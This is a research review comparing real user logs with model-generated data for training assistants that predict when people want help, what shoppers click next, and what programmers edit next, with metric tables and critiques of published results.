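F1 combines precision (the share of the model's offers that people wanted) and recall (the share of wanted offers that the model made) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is useful when people rarely need help, because a model can't get a good score by staying silent. But it doesn't directly count the times a model was right to stay silent, so an assistant that interrupts constantly can score higher than it should.

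Embedding similarity measures how close a predicted question is to the real one, so an inexact prediction can get partial credit. In tests by Tang and colleagues, six models without fine-tuning scored between 0.275 and 0.286 when simply asked for an answer. Their accuracy at naming the kind of help needed ranged from 28% to 37%, so the similarity score barely reflected a difference that a user might notice. A prediction can also be close to the real question but wrong, as when a model predicts a request to translate a letter into German and the user wants it in French.

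A model judge can take such differences into account. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses one to decide whether a simulated user criticises the assistant, then calculates F1 against what real users did in 4,000 conversations. It scores the realism of the wording separately, which is sensible because a simulated user can sound human and still complain at the wrong moments.

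But the judge itself needs checking. Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 50 items per task, and it agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness items but only 60% of the summaries. Li and colleagues object that similarity scores and judges trained to imitate people both lack an objective standard. Their calendar test has one because they fix the correct entry beforehand, but few kinds of help have a single right answer.

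### When the test users are generated too

So far the test data have been real. If a language model also generates the test users, a good score may show only that a model performs well with users invented by another model.

Zhang and colleagues examined this for assistants that adapt to their users. They used Llama-3.3-70B to extract lasting facts about each user from conversations, such as "user is a Java developer". Three annotators checked 1,983 of these attributes from 47 real users and 30 users in three generated data sets. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations problematic. A model used to sort the flagged attributes classed more than half as overgeneralisations, such as the claim that someone "is learning French" after a single translation request. Conversations for invented users are usually written to express an existing profile, which probably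 makes the profile easier to recover.

The annotators were judging strangers and agreed only moderately, so the 22% is a rough figure. It also measures how hard the test is and does not show which data would train a better extractor.

The other two stages of the study compared human and model judgement, using the real users' attributes. Annotators considered about 20% of the attributes relevant to a new request, while five language models considered 40–60% relevant. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so a panel of model judges could have looked reliable while sharing the same mistake. When the models then wrote personalised replies, annotators rated 54.6% of them no better than a generic reply. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference, the annotators' average was 3.2 and the model judges' averages ranged from 3.4 to 4.0.

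Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, went further and asked the users themselves. Their system, MySQA, writes research reports. It infers a researcher's profile from papers the researcher has chosen, suggests ways to tailor the report, and writes it. The team first tested MySQA on 291 pairs, each with one question and one simulated user, who was represented by a set of papers by a real author. MySQA did well on most of the 16 automatic measures.

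After the offline tests, 21 researchers who already used such tools each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, so the offline tests were not far off. But their 1,044 judgements revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, including profiles that applied one paper's views to all of a person's work and suggestions that were too narrow. Some of these omissions were to be expected, because the offline measures covered only clear-cut errors.

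Balepur and colleagues therefore tested whether model judges could find the problems when told what to look for. They gave four judges definitions and examples of each error, along with the material the user had seen. For every output a user disliked, the test included two the same user liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that.

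Both studies compare ways of testing an assistant, and neither trains one assistant on real users and another on simulated ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It trains a separate assistant with each of several user simulators, then rates each simulator by how well its assistant works with real people.

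## Predicting when a computer user wants help: a matched test and the role of timing

Without any training for the task, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly judged whether a computer user wanted help in 57.3% of test cases. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% after Tang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 741 moments from volunteers' logs, but only to 62.1% after fine-tuning on 741 model-generated moments.

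ProAgentBench also found that people's interactions come in bursts, while model-generated ones are spaced far more evenly. The accuracy gap is probably real, but the evidence that this difference in timing causes it is much weaker.

### Two tasks and a balanced test

Tang and colleagues call the yes-or-no decision "when to assist". In the other task, "how to assist", the model picks one of the 16 kinds of help and predicts what the person is about to ask. They chose a five-minute summary after trying windows from ten seconds to ten minutes. Longer windows gradually improved the yes-or-no answers, but the choice of the kind of help hardly improved beyond five minutes.

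The split is by time within each person's history, and the quiet moments in the test resemble the moments before a request.

The published scores reveal how many test moments were requests for help. Call that share *p*. The untrained Llama caught 85.7% of the requests, so it missed 14.3% of them. Its precision was 54.7%, so every 54.7 correct offers came with 45.3 needless ones. Its needless offers therefore made up 0.857*p* × 45.3/54.7, or 0.710*p*, of the test. Missed requests and needless offers together are all its errors, and its accuracy of 57.3% puts those at 42.7%:

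0.143*p* + 0.710*p* = 0.427, so *p* = 0.50

With requests making up half of the moments, a program that always answers "help" matches the untrained Llama's F1 of 66.7%.

Larger models given only a prompt didn't do much better. The six models' accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 64.4%, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring highest. GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the requests but was right in only 54.9% of all cases, because it also offered help at most of the moments without a request. These scores show how hard the task is, but not which training data are better.

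### Results of the matched comparison

For the comparison of data sources, Tang and colleagues used two base models and two training methods, ordinary SFT and LoRA.

| Model and method | Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Right category of help | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 57.3% | 66.7% | 32.3% | 0.275 |
| Llama, SFT | Generated | 62.1% | 70.2% | 34.8% | 0.312 |
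| Llama, SFT | Logged | 74.0% | 78.5% | 42.1% | 0.385 |
| Llama, LoRA | Generated | 60.5% | 68.9% | 33.6% | 0.298 |
| Llama, LoRA | Logged | 71.2% | 76.3% | 40.5% | 0.372 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 51.7% | 66.1% | 35.3% | 0.276 |
| Qwen, SFT | Generated | 54.8% | 67.8% | 36.2% | 0.295 |
| Qwen, SFT | Logged | 63.5% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 0.358 |
| Qwen, LoRA | Generated | 53.2% | 67.1% | 35.9% | 0.288 |
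| Qwen, LoRA | Logged | 61.8% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 0.345 |

Generated data improved every score, but by less than logged data did. For Llama with SFT, generated data raised accuracy by 4.8 points and logs raised it by 16.7, so the recovered share (the gain from generated data divided by the gain from logs) is 29%. The other shares are mostly lower.

| Recovered share | Accuracy | F1 | Category of help | Similarity |
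|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | 29% | 30% | 26% | 34% |
| Llama, LoRA | 23% | 23% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen, SFT | 26% | 27% | 14% | 23% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 15% | 20% | 12% | 17% |

Across the whole data set, 35.1% of the requests are for looking up information. If the test items have the same mix, a program that always answers "information lookup" would get a category score of 35.1%, higher than both the untrained Llama and the Llama trained on generated data. The best category score, 42.1%, is only seven points above this baseline, so the models may have learned little more from the logs than which kinds of request are common.

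The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Repeating the calculation of *p*, the share of positive items, gives 49.8% to 50.2% for the models trained on generated data but 52.4% to 54.2% for the four trained on logs. The share should be the same for every model if they all answered the same items, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. If half the items were positive, the precision and recall of the log-trained Llama (SFT) would imply an accuracy of 76.0%, two points above the published figure. The cause is unclear, but correcting the accuracy this way would widen the gap between the two kinds of data.

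### Most of the gain is in staying quiet

Precision and recall also show which mistakes the training removed. Here are the offers each SFT model would make, assuming a balanced test. Where two figures appear, the published accuracy and precision give slightly different answers.

| Model | Training data | Offers at 100 moments when help was wanted | Offers at 100 quiet moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 86 | 71 |
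| Llama | Generated | 86 | 62 |
| Llama | Logged | 87 | 35–39 |
| Qwen | None | 94 | 91 |
| Qwen | Generated | 93 | 83–84 |
| Qwen | Logged | 90 | 59–63 |

Llama detected almost as many real needs before training as after it. Training on the logs mainly reduced its unneeded offers of help, and training on generated data reduced them much less. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in 2024. Their fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, trained mainly on generated events, had the highest F1 in their test on real events, at 66.07%, but still tended to offer as much help as it could.

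One possible reason is that the models that write such data tend to infer needs that users don't have. One test case was the Edge user from the beginning of this report, who had several tabs open and wanted no help. A model correctly said that no help was needed when it answered directly, but when prompted to reason step by step, it said that several open tabs might cause "information overload" and offered help. A generator with the same tendency would write too few examples where the user needs no help, or make them too easy to recognise. Tang and colleagues did not examine their generated examples for this, so this explanation remains a guess.

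Even the log-trained model would interrupt people often in practice. About a quarter of the recorded events involve an AI assistant. If people wanted help at that share of moments, and the remaining moments were as hard to judge as those in the test, they would want 43% to 46% of the log-trained Llama's offers and about 32% of the offers from the Llama trained on generated data. Both figures are probably too low, because many moments when people don't want help are easier to judge than the lookalikes in the test.

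### How bursty people are

Goh and Barabási wanted a common measure for the timing of very different things. In *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (2008), they found that people's emails, phone calls and library visits come in bursts, that heartbeats are highly regular, and that the spacing of a given letter in *David Copperfield* is close to random. The usual formula for burstiness, as given by Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, is

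B = (s − m) / (s + m)

where m is the mean of the gaps between events and s is their standard deviation. B is −1 if all gaps are equal and about 0 if events happen at random. It approaches 1 when long silences separate dense clusters of events.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot eleven questions in a morning. Nine of the ten gaps between questions last one minute, and one lasts 91 minutes because of a meeting. The mean gap is 10 minutes and the variance is (9 × 9² + 81²)/10 = 729, so the standard deviation s is 27 minutes. That gives B = (27 − 10)/(27 + 10) = 17/37, or 0.46. Eleven questions at ten-minute intervals would have the same mean gap but a B of −1.

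Tang and colleagues report a burstiness (B) of 0.787 for people, which means that the standard deviation is 8.4 times the mean, and 0.166 for a language model, which means that it is only 1.4 times the mean. The human figure is in line with other records. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.67 for emails at the energy company Enron and 0.83 for those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

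The distributions also differ in shape, with a power law fitting the human gaps and an exponential curve fitting the model's. Gaps follow an exponential curve when events are equally likely at every moment, and long gaps are then extremely rare. If the mean gap is 10 minutes, only about one gap in 22,000 exceeds 100 minutes. Under a power law, long gaps become rare much more slowly. With an exponent of 1.8, a gap ten times as long is only about six times as rare.

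The number of events also affects B, so comparing short and long records is risky. Kim and Jo show that *n* gaps can't produce a ratio s/m above √(*n* − 1). With ten gaps, B can't exceed 0.5, so the chatbot example is already close to the maximum. A B of 0.787 needs at least 72 gaps. If the model's sequences were much shorter than the human ones, they would look too regular for that reason alone. For a sequence of ten gaps, Kim and Jo's corrected measure would turn 0.166 into 0.34, which would narrow the difference between people and the model considerably but not remove it.

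### The schedule may be at fault, not the model

Low burstiness can come from how the language model represents human behaviour or from the program that controls when the model can act. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares some researchers with ProAgentBench, examines this question. It started from 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen. Among the volunteers with at least 50 recorded activities, two thirds were bursty. Restricting the data to daytime hours hardly changed the distribution, so sleep doesn't explain the burstiness.

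Their ordinary simulator asks all the simulated volunteers at fixed steps whether they want to act. It produced a median B of −0.14, which is slightly more regular than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the schedule, which has no way for one action to make another more likely. They then added a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event raises the rate of further events for a while:

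rate at time *t* = μ + Σ α e^(−β(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the person's basic rate of activity. Each earlier event, at time *tᵢ*, adds α to the rate, and this increase fades at a rate set by β. The process, fitted to the real records, set when each simulated volunteer acted, and the language model chose only which task to join and whether to commit. The median B rose to about 0.37, still well below the median of about 0.65 for real volunteers classed as bursty.

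Miao and colleagues used the email data to test another option, letting the model choose the times. They compared the strength of the simulated daily rhythm with the real one. The error was 0.58 when every simulated person woke at three-hour intervals, 0.36 when the model was asked when each person would next check their mail, and 0.15 when a Hawkes process with a weekly timetable set the times. So the fixed schedule caused part of the problem, but the model's own choices were also unrealistic. Daily rhythm is related to burstiness but isn't the same thing.

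Both repairs need only the timings from real logs. A developer could collect timestamps without screenshots or text, which would avoid most of the privacy problems with logs. So if timing were the main defect of generated data, it would be fairly easy to fix.

### Does timing explain the accuracy gap?

ProAgentBench doesn't establish what role timing plays. The burstiness of 0.166 for model-generated data was measured on a different set from the 741 generated examples used for training, so the burstiness of the training examples is unknown. There is also no experiment that changes only the timing.

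Timing could matter in principle. In the chatbot example, every gap between questions is either 1 minute or 91 minutes long. Once two minutes have passed without a question, the gap must be a long one, and the assistant should stay quiet. If questions came at random, the time since the last one would not help predict the next, so a model trained on randomly spaced requests would not have this cue to learn from.

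However, bursts help with prediction only to a limited extent. Goh and Barabási found that human activity, unlike earthquakes, has little *memory*, meaning that the length of one gap is little help in predicting the length of the next, even though both come in bursts. So the time since a person's last request can help predict the next one, but the pattern of earlier gaps is of little use.

The test's design removes much of the remaining information. It leaves out idle periods, where burstiness is most visible, and fixes the share of requests at half. The model still sees the five-minute summary, which may show that the person has just used an AI assistant. In bursty records, that would be a strong sign that they will soon use it again. This could account for some of the log-trained model's advantage, but the published experiments don't isolate this effect.

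A direct test would keep the screens and labels from the 741 logged examples and replace only the times and durations with generated ones. If accuracy fell from 74% towards 62%, timing would be the main cause of the gap. If it stayed near 74%, researchers could look for another cause.

Logs also hold useful information unrelated to bursts, which may help explain the gap. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave prompted models, without fine-tuning, simple statistics from the logs on how often people turned to an AI assistant in each application and which kinds of help went with which applications and words in window titles. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 54.9% to 65.9%. These statistics don't include the gaps between events. The comparison isn't matched, because no model received the same kind of statistics from generated data.

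### Objections to the size of the gap and to its direction

The test data come from the same source as the logged training data, which probably inflates the gap. A later release of the data covers only 17 participants, mostly on Chinese Windows desktops, who don't represent the general population, according to its description. With that many participants, 741 examples would average about 44 per person. Since each person's history was split by time, the log-trained model was almost certainly tested on people who were also in its training data. It could learn, for example, that one of them opens a chatbot whenever a certain program is on screen.

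The definition of "wanting help" gives the logs another advantage. Someone who was stuck and searched the web instead of asking an AI assistant counts as not wanting help. A generated example based on a more sensible definition can therefore teach the model to give answers that are scored as wrong. The style of the input may also matter, since a model wrote the event descriptions in the logs and a different procedure produced the generated examples.

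These objections mostly concern the size of the gap, but they could also affect its direction if the aim is to serve new users. If the log-trained model's lead came entirely from fitting 17 people and one labelling rule, it could disappear on new users. Researchers could check this with the released data by training on 16 participants, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for all 17.

Adapting the conversation generator of Sun and colleagues to screen activity may have produced poor examples. A better generator could recover more than 29% of the improvement. That would shrink the gap, but it is no reason to expect generated data to outperform real logs.

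Chance in the selection of test items is unlikely to explain the result with Llama. If the two scores came from separate sets of independent items, about 120 items per model would be enough to make an 11.9-point gap statistically significant. If standard errors were three times as large because many items come from the same person, it would take about a thousand. Tang and colleagues publish no error bars or repeated training runs. Training on logs gave the higher score in all 16 comparisons in the results table, but all of them use the same two training sets, so one unusually bad generated set would have produced the same pattern.

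### A similar result with programmers

The study closest to a replication is *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 1,246 professional developers in their code editors for three days. For each recorded session, the researchers generated a matching one using the method of Lu and colleagues. The generator received the developer's job, experience and main technologies, and had to produce the same number of actions from the same eight types. This comparison is better controlled than that of Tang and colleagues, who report matching their two training sets only on the number of examples.

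The timing also differed here. Gaps between real actions peak near a tenth of a second and again at tens of seconds, which fits quick runs of activity separated by pauses to read or think. The generated gaps have a single peak at around one second. A simulator could match the average gap and still miss both peaks in the real data.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models to predict what a developer was trying to do. They tested all the models on real sessions and used a judge model to check whether each prediction meant the same as the recorded intent.

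| Training data | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53% | 2.24% | 1.84% |
| Generated | 1.97% | 1.65% | 1.32% |
| Logged | 5.84% | 4.93% | 3.76% |
| Generated, then logged | 7.63% | 6.52% | 5.21% |

All the scores are low, but training on logs beat training on generated data for every model. The recovered shares are negative, from −17% for Qwen to −27% for LLaMA, because training on generated data alone left the models slightly worse than before. That drop may be due to chance, since for Qwen it amounts to about four answers out of 759. Qwen got about 29 more answers right when trained on logs than when trained on generated data, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

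This supports the direction of the result in ProAgentBench, with different people, a different generator and far more participants. It doesn't confirm the 11.9-point gap, because predicting what a programmer intends is a different task from deciding whether to interrupt one, and it doesn't test timing separately. When Li and colleagues removed one type of action at a time from the input of a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaving out the edits lowered its score from 13.57% to 4.22%, while no other removal lowered it by as much as two points. So most of the useful information was in the content of people's edits, at least for that model.

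The last row of the table shows a condition that ProAgentBench does not include, training on generated sessions first and real ones afterwards. This gave the best score with all three models, between 1.5 and 1.8 points above training on logs alone. For any single model, a lead that small could be due to chance, and the combined training also used more examples than either source alone. Still, for a developer with 741 logged moments, generated data is worth trying as a first stage.

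## Predicting a shopper's next click: the mix and order of actions

A model can try to predict each of an online shopper's actions from the ones before it. Here is a short session from *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which recorded shoppers on Amazon.

| Part of the task | In this session |
|---|---|
| Page seen | Search results for "tee conector" |
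| Action so far | Searched for "tee conector" |
| Next action | Searched for "tee connector" |
| Prediction of a model fine-tuned on logs | Search for "tee connector" |
| Prediction of a prompted model (Claude) | Click on a 30-pack in the results |

The shopper noticed a typo and tried again. Claude's prediction would have got the shopper to a product sooner, which isn't what happened.

The model predicts whether the shopper will click something, type a search, or leave the site. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the shopper's action exactly, including which button was clicked or what words were searched. The model reads each page as HTML, the code behind a web page, with the scripts and styling removed. An example page for "pressure washer" lists five products and more than 30 filters, 17 of them for colour, so many wrong clicks are possible.

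### Logs against prompts

The data set, called ShopCART, has 230,965 actions from 31,865 sessions. The sessions came from 3,526 customers who had opted into a beta test and agreed to data collection. Customers left without buying in 86% of the sessions.

| Model | Training | Next action correct | F1 for purchase or no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model | None | 11.86% | 20.01% |
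| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logs | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logs plus model-written reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

A small model trained on logs beat much larger models that had only a prompt, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But the table compares training on logs with prompting, and includes no model trained on generated shopping sessions. Part of Qwen's 12-point gain may come from learning the site's button names and the expected answer format, which generated sessions could also teach.

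The scores also look less impressive next to a trivial program that always predicts that the shopper will leave. Sessions average 7.2 actions, and the model has to predict all but the first. The program gets one action right in each of the 86% of sessions that end without a purchase. Lu, Huang and colleagues average accuracy over sessions, so the program would score about 0.86/6.2, or 14%, if the test sessions have the same mix of endings and those without a purchase are about as long as the rest. That is higher than every prompted model's score and only about three points below the score of Qwen trained on logs. Always predicting a purchase would also beat every prompted model on F1, with a score of about 24% if purchases count as the positive class.

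### Prompted models buy too soon

Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter, correcting typos and changing their keywords. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep the first search, narrow it with filters and then buy. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the human mix of actions.

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a second set of recordings. A browser extension logged what 51 people did while shopping on Amazon over four weeks. In the cleaned data, filters made up 1.8% of clicks and reviews 20.8%. Of the 902 actions in the test set, 40 were departures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B never predicted a departure, and DeepSeek-R1 predicted five. GPT-4.1 was much closer, with 29, and also had the best accuracy, at about 22%.

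Lu, Huang and colleagues suspect that the models buy too much because developers train and test them on completing tasks, and completing a task on a shopping site means buying something. This plausibly explains part of the problem, but their prompt may also have contributed. They told the models to pretend to be a user "searching for a product to purchase" and described leaving as something dissatisfied shoppers do. Neither description fits people who are only browsing. A fairer test would include the real frequency of each action in the prompt. Tang and colleagues did much the same for the laptop assistant, and simple usage statistics raised accuracy without fine-tuning.

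These prompted models date from 2025 or earlier. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (Bissa, Vyas and Jain, 2026) tested newer ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a related task: writing the reason behind a user's action. Each answer was scored on its similarity to the recorded reason, using data drawn partly from OPeRA sessions. The two prompted models scored 0.46 and 0.48, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.78. Some of that lead probably comes from matching the style of the recorded reasons, which can be as terse as "check cart". Gemma-4-26B, a larger model fine-tuned on the same data, scored 0.44, so fine-tuning doesn't always help this much.

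### Model-written reasons for real actions

The last row of the ShopCART table mixes real and generated material. The actions come from shoppers, but the logs don't include their reasons, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one for each action. Claude received the page, the shopper's action and an example from a real person who had thought aloud while shopping. The fine-tuned model learned to write a reason before each action.

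Lu, Huang and colleagues tried this with six small models. Adding the reasons improved F1 for the session outcome, which is whether the shopper buys, in all six models, but improved next-action accuracy in only four. Accuracy fell from 14.53% to 11.88% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 11.13% to 7.53% for Llama-3.2-1B, and rose by only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

The explanation may lie in the instructions to Claude, which state that a departure means the shopper found nothing they wanted. The reasons Claude writes for departures are therefore probably similar, and a fine-tuned model that has just written such a reason will nearly always predict a departure next. This can improve the score even when the reason is false, for example when the shopper closed the browser because dinner was ready. Lu, Huang and colleagues say they want reasons that improve predictions, not a record of what people thought.

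Reasons from real shoppers are scarce. The OPeRA extension prompted shoppers for a reason after a small random share of their actions and collected 604. None of these studies made the matched comparison of training one model on real reasons and another on model-written ones.

*ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar benefit. It measured how far simulated shoppers were from the individuals they imitated, on OPeRA and on logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. On Taobao the distance was 34.3 for a prompted model, 29.8 after fine-tuning and 25.2 after fine-tuning with reasons. On OPeRA the corresponding distances were 31.0, 26.5 and 24.3.

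### Reinforcement learning on real actions

With reinforcement learning, a model can earn partial credit for a near miss, such as the right kind of action on the wrong button. In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on a larger version of ShopCART and then applied reinforcement learning. Exact accuracy rose from 16.8% to 27.7%, a relative gain of 65%.

That gain looks different when broken down by action. The last row shows the trivial program again, with values calculated from the number of test examples of each kind.

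| | 690 clicks | 677 searches | 512 departures | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.9% | 3.8% | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.4% | 7.5% | 81.8% | 27.7% |
| Always predicting a departure | 0% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |

About 80% of the additional correct answers were departures. Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving far more credit for a correct button name or search than for a correct departure, but this only partly worked. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached the same 27.7% overall by getting 97% of the departures right and almost no clicks. The 3-billion-parameter model did improve on clicks and searches but still got more than 90% of them wrong.

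Departures are much rarer in OPeRA, so a model can't gain much by predicting them. In *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B predicted 7.3% of OPeRA actions correctly with only a prompt, 24.7% after reinforcement learning alone, 35.1% after fine-tuning alone and 39.6% after both. The model trained only with reinforcement learning predicted clicks almost every time and never predicted a departure. Reinforcement learning seems to work best after fine-tuning has taught the model to predict the rarer actions.

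The best model in that study also received a description of the shopper, based on a survey and an interview. Swapping these descriptions between shoppers lowered accuracy from 39.6% to 28.9%, so the model was using information about the individual. Removing them lowered accuracy by less than two points.

Even at 39.6% accuracy, about six in ten predictions were wrong. Some errors may be unavoidable, because people click partly at random and might not repeat their own choices. Nobody has measured how well a perfect predictor could do. The models also lack information that shoppers have. *See, Think, Act* (2025) criticises earlier work for using only text, when people choose products partly by looking at them.

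### Generated shopping sessions as training data

Unlike the work above, *SimTrace*, by Lu, Xie and colleagues, tests generated sessions against real ones. As described earlier, an AI agent re-enacts real sessions in a working copy of an online shop. The real logs come from shops other than Amazon and record only broad events, such as searches, product views and additions to the cart.

The researchers choose sessions that cover many products and balance three outcomes: browsing only, abandoning a cart and going to checkout. They replace identifiers with codes, and a coding agent builds the copy of the shop for about $60 per site. A second agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, works through each session. Before every click, a checking step tests whether the page allows it, whether it fits the real session and whether a real user would plausibly do it. If a click fails any of these tests, the agent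 tries again.

Lu, Xie and colleagues compared five ways of generating sessions, which helps show how much the real session contributes. This table shows three of them, scored from 0 (identical to the real sessions) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

| What guided the model | Outcomes | Which action follows which | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the shopper | 0.294 | 0.430 | 0.674 |
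| A real session, in the prompt | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.218 |
| A real session, with the full *SimTrace* method | Below 0.001 | 0.227 | 0.180 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the model a real session to follow. The outcomes match so well because the model could see how that session ended. These figures therefore measure how closely the model follows a session it was given. It did much worse when it had only a description and had to work out the order of actions itself.

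For the training test, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen3.5-9B, one on 50 real sessions from OPeRA, one on generated sessions, and one on both. They tested each version on other OPeRA sessions and scored it on exact matches and on two measures of whether it predicted the right kind of action.

- Generated sessions alone improved on the untrained model by 11.9 to 20.6 points, depending on the measure.
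- The 50 real sessions alone did better than the generated ones.
- Both together beat the real sessions alone by another 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Generated sessions also produced a large gain over prompting, so ShopCART's gain over prompting is weak evidence that real logs are better training data. The direct comparison between real and generated sessions does favour real data. The released set has 1,513 generated sessions, so if the model trained on all of them, 50 real sessions worked better than about thirty times as many generated ones.

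Adding generated sessions to the real ones helped because the generated sessions covered more of what can appear on a page. In 40 test cases, the shopper clicked a suggested search term. The model trained only on real sessions got none right and usually predicted the search box or search button, which were very common in its training data. The model trained on both kinds of session got 22 right. It also predicted clicks on "scent", an option in neither training set, probably because the generated sessions included "flavor". More real sessions might have had the same effect, but a small shop may not have them.

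### A different website or a different kind of shopper

The generated sessions came from other shops, while the test took place on Amazon. Lu, Xie and colleagues examined the remaining errors and found three mismatches, all concerning the websites and how they record behaviour.

The first is how finely the logs record actions. The source logs mostly contain actions that open a new page. OPeRA also includes flicking through product photos and expanding a review, which the model did not learn to predict from the generated sessions.

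The sites also have different things to click. Amazon had panels showing reviews and products that other customers bought, but the source shops had few like them.

Finally, the same button can require a different order of actions on different sites. In the source shops, the search button opens the search box, so people click and then type, but on Amazon it submits the search, so people type and then click. A model trained on the generated sessions learned the first order and produced sequences that don't work on Amazon. Training on real sessions from the source shops would have led to the same error.

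It's tempting to conclude that the website explains the whole gap. But the test changed the website and the shopper at once. Separating them would take a third training set, of equally detailed real sessions from the other shops:

total gap = (real Amazon − real other shops) + (real other shops − generated other shops)

Each term is the score of a model trained on that data and tested on Amazon. The first bracket is the drop in score from changing websites, and the second is the drop from having a model simulate the shopper. *SimTrace* measures only the sum of the two.

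In another experiment, which gives a hint about the second bracket, Lu, Xie and colleagues trained a model on either 739 real examples or 739 re-enacted ones to predict whether a session would end in a purchase. They tested it on real sessions from the source logs. F1 was 64.4% with real data and 65.5% with generated data. The 95% interval for the difference is −3 to +5 points, so the test found no gap but could have missed a small one. Two product recommendation systems also did about equally well with either source.

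The website is therefore more likely to be the main cause. However, predicting a purchase is an easy test for generated data, because the real shopper had already determined the outcome and the main steps. Predicting the next click depends much more on the details that the agent filled in. The agent's checks may also remove some human behaviour, because they could reject a pointless click as implausible for a real user. And the generated sessions consistently covered fewer products than the real ones.

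A cleaner experiment would be to build a copy of Amazon, re-enact the same 50 OPeRA sessions there, and train one model on the original sessions and another on the re-enactments. Any gap between the models would then come from the re-enactment rather than from a difference between shops.

### Replaying logs to fill in missing detail

*SimTrace* can also supplement real data instead of replacing it. Many shops' logs can't train a next-click predictor because they don't record what was on the page. An entry might contain only a search query. To run that search, the agent has to find the search box, click it, type the query and submit it. *SimTrace* saves the page and a screenshot at each step, so one line of a log becomes several complete training examples.

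The replay also handles redesigned shops. If a button has moved since the original visit, repeating the old clicks would fail, but the agent can look for another way to reach the same product.

The replay keeps the order of the shopper's main events, such as viewing two products and adding one to the cart, but the route between them is the agent's guess. If the shopper reached the second product through a recommendation and the agent used the search box, a model trained on the replay will learn the agent's route. This may hardly matter for predicting purchases, but it matters for predicting the next click because the clicks along the route are among those the model has to predict.

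## Predicting a programmer's next edit: unfinished work and moments of no action

Developers of coding assistants usually compare logs with data they reconstructed from finished code, not data that a language model wrote. Real programmers wrote the code in both cases, and the reconstructed data lacks only the steps they took to write it. The comparison therefore isolates what any method loses when it works backwards from a finished product.

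GitHub ran into this problem with next edit suggestions, a feature it added to its coding assistant Copilot in February 2025. A model predicts the next change a programmer will make, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model runs many times a minute, so it often has to suggest nothing.

### From pull requests to recorded sessions

*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) reports that GitHub's engineers first trained a model on the company's own pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. This model performed worse than an untuned language model. It avoided editing unfinished code and the line the user was typing, and it often suggested no edit.

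GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. Supervised fine-tuning on these sessions produced the first model to beat the untuned models. A small, carefully curated set of sessions worked better than a larger, less curated one.

GitHub is describing its own product, and it gives no scores, data set sizes or base model for these comparisons. It has little reason to invent a failed first attempt, though. It also doesn't say whether it curated the pull requests as carefully as the sessions, so the two attempts may have differed in more than the source of their data.

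### What a pull request leaves out

Suppose a programmer adds tax to a function that sums prices. The pull request shows the removed lines with a minus and the new ones with a plus:

```diff
- def total(prices):
-     return sum(prices)
+ def total(prices, tax):
+     return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)

- print(total(cart))
+ print(total(cart, 0.2))
```

A recording of the same work might look like this:

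| Time | What the programmer does | Line afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Adds a parameter | `def total(prices, tax):` |
| 5 s | Adds a line to check the input | `print(prices)` |
| 14 s | Deletes that line | |
| 18 s | Starts changing the calculation | `return sum(prices) * (1 +` |
| 20 s | Finishes the change | `return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)` |
| 24 s | Reads the code without typing | |
| 45 s | Updates the call | `print(total(cart, 0.2))` |

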